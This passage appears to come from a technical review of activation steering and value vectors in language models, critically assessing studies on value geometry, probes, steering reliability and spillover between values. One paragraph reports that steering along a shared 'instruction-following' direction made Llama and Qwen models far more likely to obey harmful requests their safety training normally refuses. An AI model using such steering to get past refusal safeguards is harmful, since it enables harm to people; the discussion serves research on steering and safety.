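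It is less clear why the reversal helped. Suppose a grammar rating is the sum of the sentence's true grammatical quality and a moral bias. Reversing the bias would make sentences about good actions look ungrammatical instead of sentences about bad ones. Because morality and grammar vary independently in these sentences, the correlation with true grammar would stay the same. The improvement suggests that the reversed component cancelled moral information that reached later layers by other routes. The moral ratings also suggest this, because their correlation with human norms did not turn negative, as it would have under a complete reversal. The right amount of cancellation could well differ for other sentences, so the reversal is not yet a dependable repair.

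The projections overlapped in base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, so instruction tuning isn't needed to produce the overlap. Cho and colleagues suspect it comes from the many uses of words like "good" in ordinary text, but they did not test this. They measured only ratings, so we don't know whether the confusion affects decisions in practical tasks.

### From similarities to causal arrows

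Cosine similarity can't represent a one-way influence, such as that of morality on grammar, because the similarity of A to B always equals that of B to A. A directed causal graph can represent it, because an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first would change the second.

Suppose anxiety makes a model avoid uncertainty, and avoiding uncertainty narrows its interests. All three qualities would be correlated, so a table of similarities would show three connections. The causal graph would have only two arrows, from anxiety to uncertainty avoidance and from uncertainty avoidance to breadth of interest. In that case, steering anxiety should affect the other two qualities, while steering breadth of interest should affect neither.

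In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) inferred graphs of this kind for two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They gave each model a questionnaire covering 17 values, under one blank role and 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type. They paired each role with each of 25 sparse-autoencoder features, amplifying that feature a hundredfold at the words "your values" in the prompt, which gave 2,525 sets of scores per model.

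The team then applied the Peter-Clark algorithm, a standard method for inferring causes from statistical patterns. It starts by connecting every pair of values, then deletes the connection between any two that are independent once other values are held constant. In the example above, anxiety and breadth of interest would be unrelated among answers with the same level of uncertainty avoidance, so the algorithm would delete their connection. It then gives some of the remaining connections a direction. If two unrelated values become related once a third is held constant, the algorithm points their connections toward the third, because this pattern occurs when both influence it.

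For comparison, GPT-4o generated a reference graph from Schwartz's theory and common sense. The team tested both graphs on 25 new roles and on questions they had not used to build the model's own graph. When a value changed, they measured how often the values downstream of it also changed, and how often the remaining values did.

| Model and intervention | Model's own graph: values expected to change | Model's own graph: other values | Reference graph: values expected to change | Reference graph: other values |
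|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, role prompts | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

In every row, the values that the reference graph predicted would change did so less often than the values it predicted would stay the same. The model's own graph got the order right each time, but its advantage ranged from 28 percentage points for features in Llama to only 6 for features in Gemma. Values that the model's own graph predicted would stay the same still changed about half the time. A rise or fall of any size counted as a change, so a correct prediction doesn't show whether a value became stronger or weaker.

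Kang and colleagues attribute the unexpected changes to interventions that affect several values at once. Role prompts changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while single features changed 4.3 and 4.2. These broad effects also weaken the evidence for the arrows between values. The prompts and features caused the changes in the answers, but the algorithm inferred the arrows from correlations among those answers. That inference usually assumes that no unmeasured factor changes several values together, but a job title could easily do so, as could a feature that makes the model more inclined to answer yes.

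The comparison with people is also indirect. Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible but not whether one causes another, so GPT-4o had to supply the causal links. The team also asked 47 people whether one value directly causes the other in each of 136 pairs, and the resulting graph performed much like GPT-4o's. But the survey records people's beliefs about causes, which may be wrong even about people. The 17 "values" also include social cynicism and anxiety disorder, which Schwartz would not count as values. The study therefore shows that these two models don't respond as either graph predicts. Finding out whether their causal structure differs from a human one would require similar interventions on people.

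### What prompting adds to a value vector

Researchers often collect examples of a value by instructing the model to hold it. The resulting vector may capture the model's response to the instruction as well as the value. Han and colleagues separated the two by comparing vectors from ordinary answers, which they call intrinsic, with vectors from instructed answers, which they call prompted.

The two vectors for a value had positive cosine similarity at every layer, so they overlap. To isolate what was distinctive about the prompted vector $p$, the team removed the part that lies along the intrinsic vector $i$:

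$$p_{\perp} = p - \frac{p \cdot i}{i \cdot i}\, i$$

If $i$ is (2, 0) and $p$ is (2, 1), this leaves (0, 1). Swapping the two vectors in the formula gives the part found only in the intrinsic vector.

The team steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each whole vector and each leftover part, then gave it one of Schwartz's questionnaires in English. The average score for the steered value, on a six-point scale, rose by 1.86 with the intrinsic vector and by 2.44 with the prompted one. The leftover part alone raised it by 0.23 for the intrinsic vector and by 1.31 for the prompted one. Prompting therefore seems to add something that raises questionnaire scores by itself.

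However, that contribution may not reflect the value very much. When the model wrote freely and GPT-4o scored the text out of ten, the leftover parts had nearly equal effects, 0.57 for the intrinsic vector and 0.52 for the prompted one. Prompted steering also made the writing more repetitive. When the target value was achievement, prompted steering often produced words like "achievement", "growth" and "goals", whereas intrinsic steering produced more ordinary words such as "work" and "project".

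The differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors were also similar across all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. If prompting only made each value stronger, we would expect the differences to vary more from value to value. Han and colleagues proposed that the common direction makes the model follow instructions. They tested this by steering along the average difference, which corresponds to no particular value. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B became far more likely to obey harmful instructions that their safety training normally makes them refuse. Steering also improved compliance with requests about grammatical gender in translation, but it barely helped with strict output formats that the models could not produce reliably.

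The method for building the prompted vectors may explain this. Among answers to a value instruction, the ones that express the value are also the ones that obeyed. Subtracting the average of the other answers therefore leaves a vector that combines the value with obedience. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the two coincide in nearly all of them. Steering with a benevolence vector built from prompted examples could make a model score as more benevolent on a questionnaire and also make it easier to talk into causing harm.

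The steering experiments show causal effects, and the team extended its evaluation to four other models with up to 32 billion parameters. It's less clear how far the intrinsic vectors represent values intrinsic to the model. A user's question can encourage an answer that expresses a value without naming that value, as a question about getting a raise does with achievement, so ordinary answers may also reflect some compliance.

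### Detecting a value and changing a decision

A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a concept is present. A linear probe assigns a weight to each number in the activation, and these weights form a direction that researchers can use for steering. A probe that detects a concept well may not steer well. Han and colleagues trained probes that recognised expressed values with an F1 score of about 0.95, where 1 means perfect detection. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the intrinsic probes raised questionnaire scores by 1.72, compared with 2.41 for the difference between averages. The probes also did worse for prompted values and on Llama-3.1-8B. Han and colleagues used the same steering strength for both kinds of vector, so the comparison is fair only if the vectors' lengths also matched.

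A probe can detect a value very well even when steering along its direction has little effect. Suppose that expressing a value raises two numbers in the activation by 2 each, so the difference between averages is (2, 2). The first number also varies for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 16, while the second has a variance of 1. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives the probe's direction as (0.125, 2) and favors the less noisy second number. If the later layers use only the first number to choose an answer, steering along this direction will have very little effect because it barely changes that number.

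Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, used probes for both purposes on six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their ten values included patriotism, equality, curiosity and courage. They trained the probes on abstract explanations of each value, then tested them on new explanations, short stories that might involve the value, and the models' reasoning about what to do. In all three, the probe for the matching value generally scored highest. This is correlational evidence that a model represents a value similarly in a definition and in a concrete event.

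The team then steered along the probes' directions and asked the model either whether a text was related to the value or which of two actions it would take. Steering changed the model's judgements about stories and its choices between actions. In one story, a baker gives soldiers an extra bun because his own son is in the service. Qwen3-8B normally classified this story as unrelated to patriotism, but classified it as related when steered strongly towards patriotism. For abstract explanations, the average probability of a "related" answer stayed near 50% at every steering strength.

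Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors that steering can't easily move. Their choice of texts could account for the result more simply. Almost all the abstract explanations were clearly related or clearly unrelated to the value, whereas the team had removed such clear-cut cases from the stories and choices. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of a "related" answer by seven. A story that starts at 50% rises to 87.5%, but an explanation at 99.9% barely rises, and one at 0.1% reaches only 0.7%. If half the explanations were of each kind, the average would move from 50% to 50.3%, which looks like no effect. The researchers acknowledge that steering mainly shifts intermediate cases. A fair comparison would need abstract passages for which the unsteered model's answer is uncertain.

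Steering caused the shifts on concrete texts, but these may not have been changes in values. One story describes a scientist as persisting out of ego and not courage. When steered towards courage, Qwen3-8B classified the story as related to courage, on the grounds that the text mentions courage as a contrast. The vector may have made the model more sensitive to mentions of the concept, or more likely to answer yes in general. The choices between actions have a similar weakness, because the template for generating them put the action that expressed the value first, as option A. A vector that made the model favour the first option would have produced the same shift. Swapping the options, and steering the model on the same scenarios with directions for other values, would help rule this out.

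## When a steering vector works on its own target

A steering vector can raise a model's average score for a value and still lower it on many individual questions. If a vector raises the score on one question by 2 and lowers it on another by 1, the average rises by 0.5 even though the score fell on half the questions.

Tan and colleagues measured this variation in 2024. They used CAA to build vectors for 40 datasets and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most of the datasets consisted of questions about personas, opinions and AI risks that a language model had written. For each test question, they recorded the gap between the raw scores of the two answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the question's steerability. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength widens the gap by 2 in favour of the answer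 that shows the trait. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half the questions had negative slopes. This may only mean that the vector had no real effect, since chance alone would then give about half the questions slightly negative slopes. In some datasets, however, the slopes formed two clusters, and sometimes one whole cluster was negative. Chance is unlikely to produce that pattern, which suggests that the vector worked on one kind of question and had the opposite effect on another.

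### Answer letters and altered prompts

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced how often (A) and (B) marked the wanted answer when they built the vectors, yet the corrigibility vector worked better when (B) was the corrigible answer. A vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when (A) was the wanted answer. On yes-or-no questions, steering was generally more effective towards "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

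Balancing the letters can't fix this, because the model's response to the vector can still depend on the letter in the question it is answering. Correcting for a model's general preference for (A) doesn't help either, because steerability measures only the change caused by steering, and that preference is present with and without it.

A useful vector also has to work when the prompt changes. In the study, vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour were added to the system prompt or the user's message. The effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for safety, since people would mostly use steering to make a model behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

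The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, so unreliable steering may depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions about it, than on the particular model.

### Directional agreement

CAA produces an average difference whether or not the individual differences resemble one another. Directional agreement measures how much they do. It is the average cosine similarity between each contrast difference $d_i$ and the steering vector $v$:

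$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(d_i, v), \qquad d_i = a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}$$

Two sets of differences can have the same average and very different agreement.

| Contrast differences | Steering vector | Cosine similarity of each to the vector | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (2, 2), (4, 0) | (3, 1) | 1.00, 0.89, 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (9, −2), (−3, 4), (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.86, −0.32, 1.00 | 0.51 |

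The difference (−3, 4) has a negative cosine similarity to the vector (3, 1), so going from the unwanted answer to the wanted one in that example means moving partly against the vector. If many new questions resemble this example, steering will probably push their answers the wrong way, and a researcher could not tell this from the vector alone.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025), tests whether agreement predicts reliable steering. It covers 36 model-written datasets of the same kind, all on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, Braun built a CAA vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 with a strength of 1, and measured how the gap between the two answers changed on 500 new questions.

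About a third of the questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six most steerable datasets, the gap widened by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the prompt style used to make the vector, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. A change of 2.1 multiplies the odds of the wanted answer over the other by about eight, which would raise its probability from 50% to 89%. On the six least steerable datasets, about half the questions moved the wrong way, and some prompt styles had a negative average effect.

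These shares count every reversal, however small. If steering narrows a gap of 6 to 5.5, the model's preference for the wanted answer falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%, but the question still counts as one that moved the wrong way.

Datasets with higher directional agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions where steering moved the answer the wrong way, and both relationships were statistically significant. These datasets' vectors also stabilized sooner as Braun added examples. For most datasets, 150 pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs.

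A related measure, the discriminability index, also predicted success. Braun projected the positive and negative activations onto the line through their two averages, then divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2)}}$$

If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 4 instead, $d'$ falls to 1 and they overlap heavily.

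### Where a single direction fails

According to Braun, CAA is too simple for some behaviours because it adds the same vector every time. This works when one direction approximates the behaviour well and fails when different examples call for different directions. Tan and colleagues had similarly suggested that what people regard as one behaviour might be several in the model.

For the difficult behaviours, Braun found that positive and negative activations overlapped along the steering vector, but two standard classifiers found other directions that separated them almost completely. This separation is not evidence that a better steering direction exists, because Braun fitted each classifier to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured the separation on those same activations. With fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups, even randomly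 labelled ones. Testing the classifiers on new activations could provide evidence of a better direction.

Low directional agreement can also come from the answer letters in the training questions, even when the behaviour has a consistent direction. Suppose that showing the behaviour always adds (2, 0) to the activation, and that choosing (A) over (B) adds (0, 3). With balanced letters, half the contrast differences are (2, 3) and half are (2, −3). Their average, (2, 0), is the behaviour's direction, but directional agreement is only 0.55.

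Braun also compared seven styles of training prompt, and the results suggest that raising agreement doesn't by itself improve steering. Some prompts began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and left out the answer letter. Their differences agreed so closely that, for most datasets, a vector from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from the full set. Yet no style steered clearly better than the others. Much of the extra agreement may have come from the instructions, which push all the examples for a behaviour in a similar direction.

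Vectors for the same behaviour built from different prompt styles sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they still tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This supports Braun's view that some behaviours are hard to steer however researchers collect the examples. It also means that directional agreement is most useful for comparing behaviours when all the vectors come from the same prompt style. The evidence for even that use comes from one model, one layer and multiple-choice tests.

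### Distance between the two groups

Steering was not reliably better when positive and negative activations were farther apart in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025). Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and impersonations of public figures such as Marie Curie. They built contrast-based vectors at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored the model's free text for the trait from 0 to 100. The distance between the two groups of activations had a linear correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score, accounting for 0.2% of the variation. Spearman's rank correlation was −0.12, and neither correlation was significant.

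This is compatible with Braun's finding because distance and directional agreement measure different things. The two averages are 3.16 apart for both sets of differences in the table above, but the agreement is 0.95 for the top row and 0.51 for the other. If every number in the top row were ten times larger, the distance would be 31.6 and the agreement would still be 0.95.

Braun's data complicate this explanation, because the more steerable datasets also tended to have larger activation differences. Steering strength may account for the discrepancy. Braun added every vector at a strength of 1 without rescaling it, so longer vectors moved the activations farther and could easily have had larger effects. Bas and Novak used strengths from 1 to 20, so long vectors may have moved the activations too far. If short vectors have too little effect and long ones too much, the overall correlation can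 be near zero even though length matters.

The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence for directional agreement than the average effect, because it depends less on the vector's length. As long as the shifts are small, doubling the length roughly doubles the effect on each question without changing which way the question moves. A more direct test would rescale all the vectors to the same length, then compare how well distance and agreement predict success on the same behaviours.

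Bas and Novak also describe the distance inconsistently, as a difference between activations in one place and between trait scores in another. If they used trait scores, their result provides little evidence about geometry.

They also found that larger training sets gave shorter average differences but better steering, with a vegan persona as the example. Averaging explains why this can happen. If the individual differences scatter randomly around a true average $\mu$ with total variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of the average of $N$ differences is

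$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Suppose $\mu$ has length 3 and the variance is 64. A vector from a single pair then has a typical length of about 8.5, while one from 100 pairs has a typical length of about 3.1. The extra length of the single-pair vector is noise, so the shorter vector is more accurate.

### Choosing the strength and the layer

Increasing the steering strength helps only up to a point. In Bas and Novak's experiments, trait scores generally rose at low strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout the range. Across all trials, steered text averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 when the researchers simply told the model to adopt the persona. If these averages include strengths well past the peak, a carefully tuned vector would reduce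 coherence and relevance less.

The best strength also varies with the behaviour, so broad claims about which types of behaviour can be steered are fragile. In one comparison, steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits (91 against 88 for the prompted Llama model) but did much worse on public figures (51 against 89). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. But persona archetypes, such as pirates, had a higher peak score than personality traits in their analysis of different strengths, and a much lower score, 67, in the comparison with prompting. Public figures scored poorly in both analyses, so the conclusion about knowledge is more secure.

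Layer choice has been more consistent. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on a separate set of questions and found that the best layer was nearly the same across many datasets, so they used layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen throughout. Bas and Novak took layer 15 from earlier work and acknowledge that some of their behaviours might respond better at other layers. Testing only one layer is not enough to establish that a behaviour is unsteerable.

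### Removing context from a value vector

It is especially easy to build a vector for the wrong thing when the target is a value, because texts about a value also tend to share a subject. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for texts that did and didn't express the value of security. Words such as "online", "digital" and "financial" were common in the positive texts, and 22 of the 25 most frequent words there were not among the most frequent in the negative texts. A vector from this dataset could easily steer a model towards the subject of computer security.

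Their method, ConVA, controls for context. GPT-4o writes a varied set of positive texts, then rewrites each one so that the character acts against the value while the scenario and sentence structure stay as similar as possible. This reduced the number of distinctive words from 22 to 8, and the examples the team gives, such as "safe" and "secure", relate to the value itself. Without this step, steering worked less well on all ten of Schwartz's original values.

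ConVA also sets the strength separately for each token. It trains a linear classifier, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, to estimate the probability that an activation expresses the value. It then makes the smallest shift along $w$ that raises this probability to a chosen level $P_0$. For an activation $a$, the size of the shift is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w \cdot a + b)}{\|w\|}$$

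Suppose $w$ is (3, 4), $b$ is −5 and $P_0$ is 0.9. The activation (1, 0) has a classifier score of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12%, so ConVA moves it by about 0.84. The activation (3, 1) has a score of 8, which corresponds to a probability above 90%, so ConVA doesn't move it. CAA would move both by the same amount.

The team applies these shifts at every layer where the classifier's accuracy on new texts exceeds 90%, except the last five, where steering made the writing less fluent. Steering several layers worked better than steering one. However, accuracy is an indirect way to choose layers, because steering may not work well at a layer where the classifier is accurate.

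On Llama-2-7B-Chat, three people judged whether the model's answers to open-ended questions prioritised the intended value. They counted 79% to 87% of ConVA's answers as successes, compared with 47% to 52% for CAA and 30% to 43% for role-play prompts. They also rated at least 99% of ConVA's answers as fluent, compared with about 86% for CAA. ConVA differs from CAA in its training texts, direction, layers and strengths, so this comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed, though the test without context control isolates one of them.

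ConVA worked about as well when a prompt told the model to play someone who rejects the value. This looks better than the imperfect transfer that Tan and colleagues found. ConVA's variable strength may be part of the reason, because its formula increases the shift if a hostile prompt pushes the activations away from the value. ConVA still controlled some values better than others, and power was one of the harder ones.

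Applying ConVA to every question lowered average accuracy on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 47.6% to 27.2%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The full method adds a gate, a separate classifier that turns steering off when a question seems unrelated to values. With it, accuracy was 45.5%, because the gate left most of these questions unsteered. A question that involves both values and facts, such as one about a medical decision, could still be steered and get a worse answer.

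### Steering to a chosen intensity

Moving a model towards a value is easier than making it express the value at a chosen intensity. For example, someone might want a model to care slightly more about tradition without making it the model's main concern. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) defines this control as the ability to produce answers whose measured intensity is close to the requested one.

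The definition requires a reliable scale. When the team asked several models to rate how strongly a text supports a value, their ratings differed 48% of the time on whether the text supported or opposed the value. Ranking the texts against one another reduced the disagreement to 29%. The team therefore had a judge model rank each answer among five reference texts with known scores, repeated this three times, and converted the rankings into a score from −10 to 10.

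Most of the experiments used prompts to steer ten models on 32 values, telling them to value or reject each one slightly or strongly. Models often moved more in one direction than the other. Prompts easily increased the hedonism that models expressed but did little to reduce it. Security mostly moved down, because the models already endorsed it so strongly that it had little room to rise. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 barely moved on benevolence even when the prompt told them to reject it strongly. Although these results come from prompting rather than activation steering, they show that a small effect can come from the model's starting point or its safety training as well as from a poor vector.

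Kim and colleagues tested activation steering in a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B. They built contrast-based vectors from Schwartz's definitions of the values and tried strengths from −10 to 10. Some values shifted, but they judged their control over intensity to be limited. They reported only the largest shift in each direction, so the results show how far the vectors could move each value, but not whether an intermediate strength would produce an intermediate intensity.

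## Whether value geometry predicts spillover between values

Abootorabi and colleagues steered models towards each of the 20 values in turn and tested them on the other 19, because a vector's effect on its target value doesn't show how it affects other values. If value geometry predicts the effects of steering, methods whose vectors resemble Schwartz's circle should also raise the values next to the target on the circle and lower those opposite it.

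### The 20-by-20 experiment

Each method gets a table with a row for each steered value and a column for each tested value. An entry is the change in how often the model picks the value-aligned answer:

$$T_{bb'} = \text{accuracy on } b' \text{ when steered towards } b \;-\; \text{accuracy on } b' \text{ without steering}$$

Suppose a model picks the tradition-aligned answer on 11 of 20 questions without steering, and on 13 when steered towards humility. The entry for humility and tradition is then +10 percentage points. The table has 380 entries off the diagonal, where the steered and tested values differ, and each of them measures spillover.

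The team ran all seven methods on two base models, Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B. They held out only 20 question pairs per value for testing, so one changed answer moves an entry by 5 points. Single entries are too noisy to interpret, so the conclusions depend on patterns across many of them.

Raw gains also mix several effects. Some vectors raise nearly every value, perhaps through a component that all 20 vectors share, and some values rise easily whichever vector is added. To remove both effects, the team subtracted each vector's average gain and each value's average gain, then added back the overall average to keep the results centred on zero.

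Here is the calculation for two steered values and two tested ones, with invented gains in percentage points:

| Steered towards | Gain on conformity | Gain on hedonism | Residual for conformity | Residual for hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 6 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Stimulation | 4 | 4 | −1 | +1 |

Both rows average 4, the columns average 5 and 3, and the overall average is 4. The residual for tradition and conformity is therefore 6 − 4 − 5 + 4 = 1.

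These residuals have the signs the circle predicts. But every raw gain is positive, and steering towards stimulation raised the model's rate of choosing the conformity answer by 4 points. Abootorabi and colleagues write that faithful steering suppresses opposing values, but their transfer scores use the residuals. A negative residual may only mean that a value rose less than average. Steering a model towards stimulation to make it less conformist could therefore make it more conformist.

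### Scoring the spread of effects

The continuous transfer score multiplies each residual by the similarity that the circle predicts for the two values, then averages the products:

$$C = \frac{1}{380}\sum_{b \neq b'} R_{bb'}\cos(18^\circ \times k_{bb'})$$

Here $R_{bb'}$ is the residual and $k_{bb'}$ is the number of steps between the values. If "conformity" in the example means conformity to rules, the weights are 0.95 and −0.59 for tradition and −0.95 and 0.95 for stimulation. The average product is 0.86. Doubling every gain would double this average, so the score depends on how strong the effects are as well as how well ordered they are.

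The hierarchical transfer score uses rank correlation to measure whether residuals fall as distance grows, so it considers only their order. It uses the same distances as the hierarchy correlation. A method scores well if its residuals are highest within a family of values and lowest between opposing groups.

The team also averaged the residuals at each of the ten distances around the circle and measured how steadily the averages fell with distance. On Qwen, this decay score ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 for contrast-based methods and from 0.08 to 0.20 for output-optimised ones, although target gains were fairly similar, at 5.5 to 11.7 points. On Llama, contrast-based methods scored from 0.43 to 0.99 and output-optimised ones scored below zero. The continuous and hierarchical scores separated the two types in the same way.

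Stronger steering explains at most part of the separation. It could explain the results for CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer on Llama, where their target gains were more than twice those of the other methods. But ODESteer's target gain on Llama was only 6.6 points, within the range of the output-optimised methods, and its effects still followed the circle better than theirs. On Qwen, SphericalSteer and OPT had nearly equal target gains, but only SphericalSteer's effects followed the circle.

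But some of the individual scores are weak evidence. A rank correlation over ten averages has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and ODESteer's 0.33 on Qwen is far below that. Abootorabi and colleagues interpret the negative scores on Llama as an inverted pattern, with more transfer to opposing values than to neighbouring ones, but chance could also produce negative scores when the effects are small.

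### What 14 results can show

Across 14 combinations of seven methods and two models, geometric fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the continuous transfer score, compared with 0.78 for target gain. The gap between the two correlations was larger for the hierarchical score, at 0.18 rather than 0.06. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that fidelity better predicts how effects spread.

The correlations are imprecise because they come from only 14 results. Even if all 14 were independent, the rough 95% intervals would be 0.56 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.84 and 0.43 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.78. A standard test for comparing two correlations that share a variable gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the continuous score doesn't establish that fidelity predicts better than target gain.

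Fidelity and target gain are hard to separate as predictors because they have a rank correlation of 0.82 in the published figures. The continuous score also grows with the size of the effects, which favours target gain. The hierarchical score is fairer in this respect, so fidelity's larger lead on that score is the better argument for fidelity.

The 14 results are not independent, either. CAA, SphericalSteer and SAS are closely related methods, and each appears twice. Every output-optimised combination also has lower fidelity than every contrast-based one. If the transfer scores were split between the two types in the same way, but ordered randomly within each type, the correlation would still average 0.74 and would reach 0.84 about one time in ten. Most of the 0.84 may therefore come from the difference between the two types of method. The correlation is weak evidence that, among contrast-based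 methods, more faithful ones spread their effects in a more human-like way.

Abootorabi and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that better geometric alignment "leads to" more human-consistent transfer. This comparison supports only the weaker claim in their note announcing the paper, that better alignment is "associated with" such transfer.

Shared texts could contribute to the association. An argument labelled with two values can help build the vector for one and also appear in the test for the other. That would make the directions more similar and increase the measured transfer between them. The output-optimised methods learned from the same dataset but didn't show the pattern, so shared texts can't be the whole explanation. But the team checked only the geometry with other versions of the texts, so we don't know how the transfer results would change.

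### Why a match across methods doesn't predict individual pairs

The correlation of 0.84 compares methods rather than pairs of values, so it doesn't show that steering one value raises others with similar directions. A method's similarities could resemble the circle for some pairs of values while its spillovers resemble it for others.

Say both have a correlation of 0.5 with the circle, close to the best fidelity that any method achieved. The correlation between the similarities and the spillovers could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 1:

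$$0.5 \times 0.5 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.5^2)(1-0.5^2)} = 0.25 \pm 0.75$$

A direct test would compare each pair's similarity with its spillover, separately for each method. The 20-by-20 tables contain the data for this.

### Tests on instruction-tuned models

The transfer experiment covered only base models, but deployed assistants are almost always instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning roughly halved CAA's fidelity on Qwen3.5-9B, so it might also weaken human-like transfer. The experiment could be run on instruction-tuned models, because Han and colleagues showed that value vectors can increase the values they target in such models.

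In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) measured spillover in free text from instruction-tuned models. They asked about climate and the environment, and steered towards four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. To build each direction, they took the model's activations on a prompt describing someone who holds the value and subtracted its activations on a neutral prompt.

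The resulting directions were very similar. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, their cosine similarities ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, averaging about 0.69. The directions are uncentred, and one shared component accounted for roughly three quarters of their variation. Pan and colleagues interpret this component as a general tendency to be opinionated.

A judge model compared steered and unsteered answers to the same question and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given value, so 50% means no average effect. Steered answers won 55.2% of comparisons on the target value and 49.4% on the other three values. If spillover had been proportional to cosine similarity, the figure for the other three would have been about 53.6%. The predicted spillover didn't appear, but steering was so weak that a small one would have been hard to detect.

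The team also used the similarities to correct the steering vectors. Suppose two value directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding the first direction moves the activation by 1 along itself and by 0.6 along the second. Adding (1, −0.75) instead moves it by 1 along the first and by 0 along the second. For any number of values, the steering strengths are

$$\alpha = G^{-1}w$$

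where $G$ is the table of cosine similarities and $w$ lists the wanted movement along each direction.

With this correction, steered answers won 56.8% of comparisons with unsteered answers on the target value and 42.9% on the other values, down from 49.4% without it. Pan and colleagues count this drop as reduced spillover. But 49.4% was already close to the 50% expected by chance, so the corrected vectors made the model emphasise the other values less than it did without steering.

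The drop is still evidence that the shared component affects behaviour, because the correction mainly removes that component. It is less clear why uncorrected steering produced no visible spillover. The 256-token limit on answers could have hidden a general increase across values, since extra text about one value would have left less room for the others.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested whether relations among some pairs of values predict how steering affects another pair. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as privacy and autonomy, and had a judge model score how well each answer preserved each value. The difference between the two scores, from −100 to 100, measured the trade-off. They learned a direction for each of 16 pairs, then used 15 of them to predict the direction for the remaining one.

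On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the predicted directions shifted the trade-off the intended way for all eight pairs tested. Reversing the steering changed the score by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions.

However, the method placed all the values on a single axis, so the geometry could only predict the direction of movement along it. Most of the tested pairs involved helpfulness or autonomy, and a general contrast between granting a request and protecting someone could predict those results correctly. The effect was small for honesty and wellbeing, a pair that doesn't fit that contrast, and some individual random directions caused large changes. The result supports a coarse shared structure in an instruction-tuned model, but it doesn't test anything as detailed as a circle of 20 values.

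Opposed values may also affect each other unequally. When Kim and colleagues prompted models to express two opposed Schwartz values at once, the models tended to favour one of them, for example conformity over hedonism. Cosine similarity is symmetrical, so it can't predict which value a model will favour.

### A parallel test with emotions

Psychologists often map emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are, so the structure of human emotions can be similarly compared with steering. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on stories about it, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed variation that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

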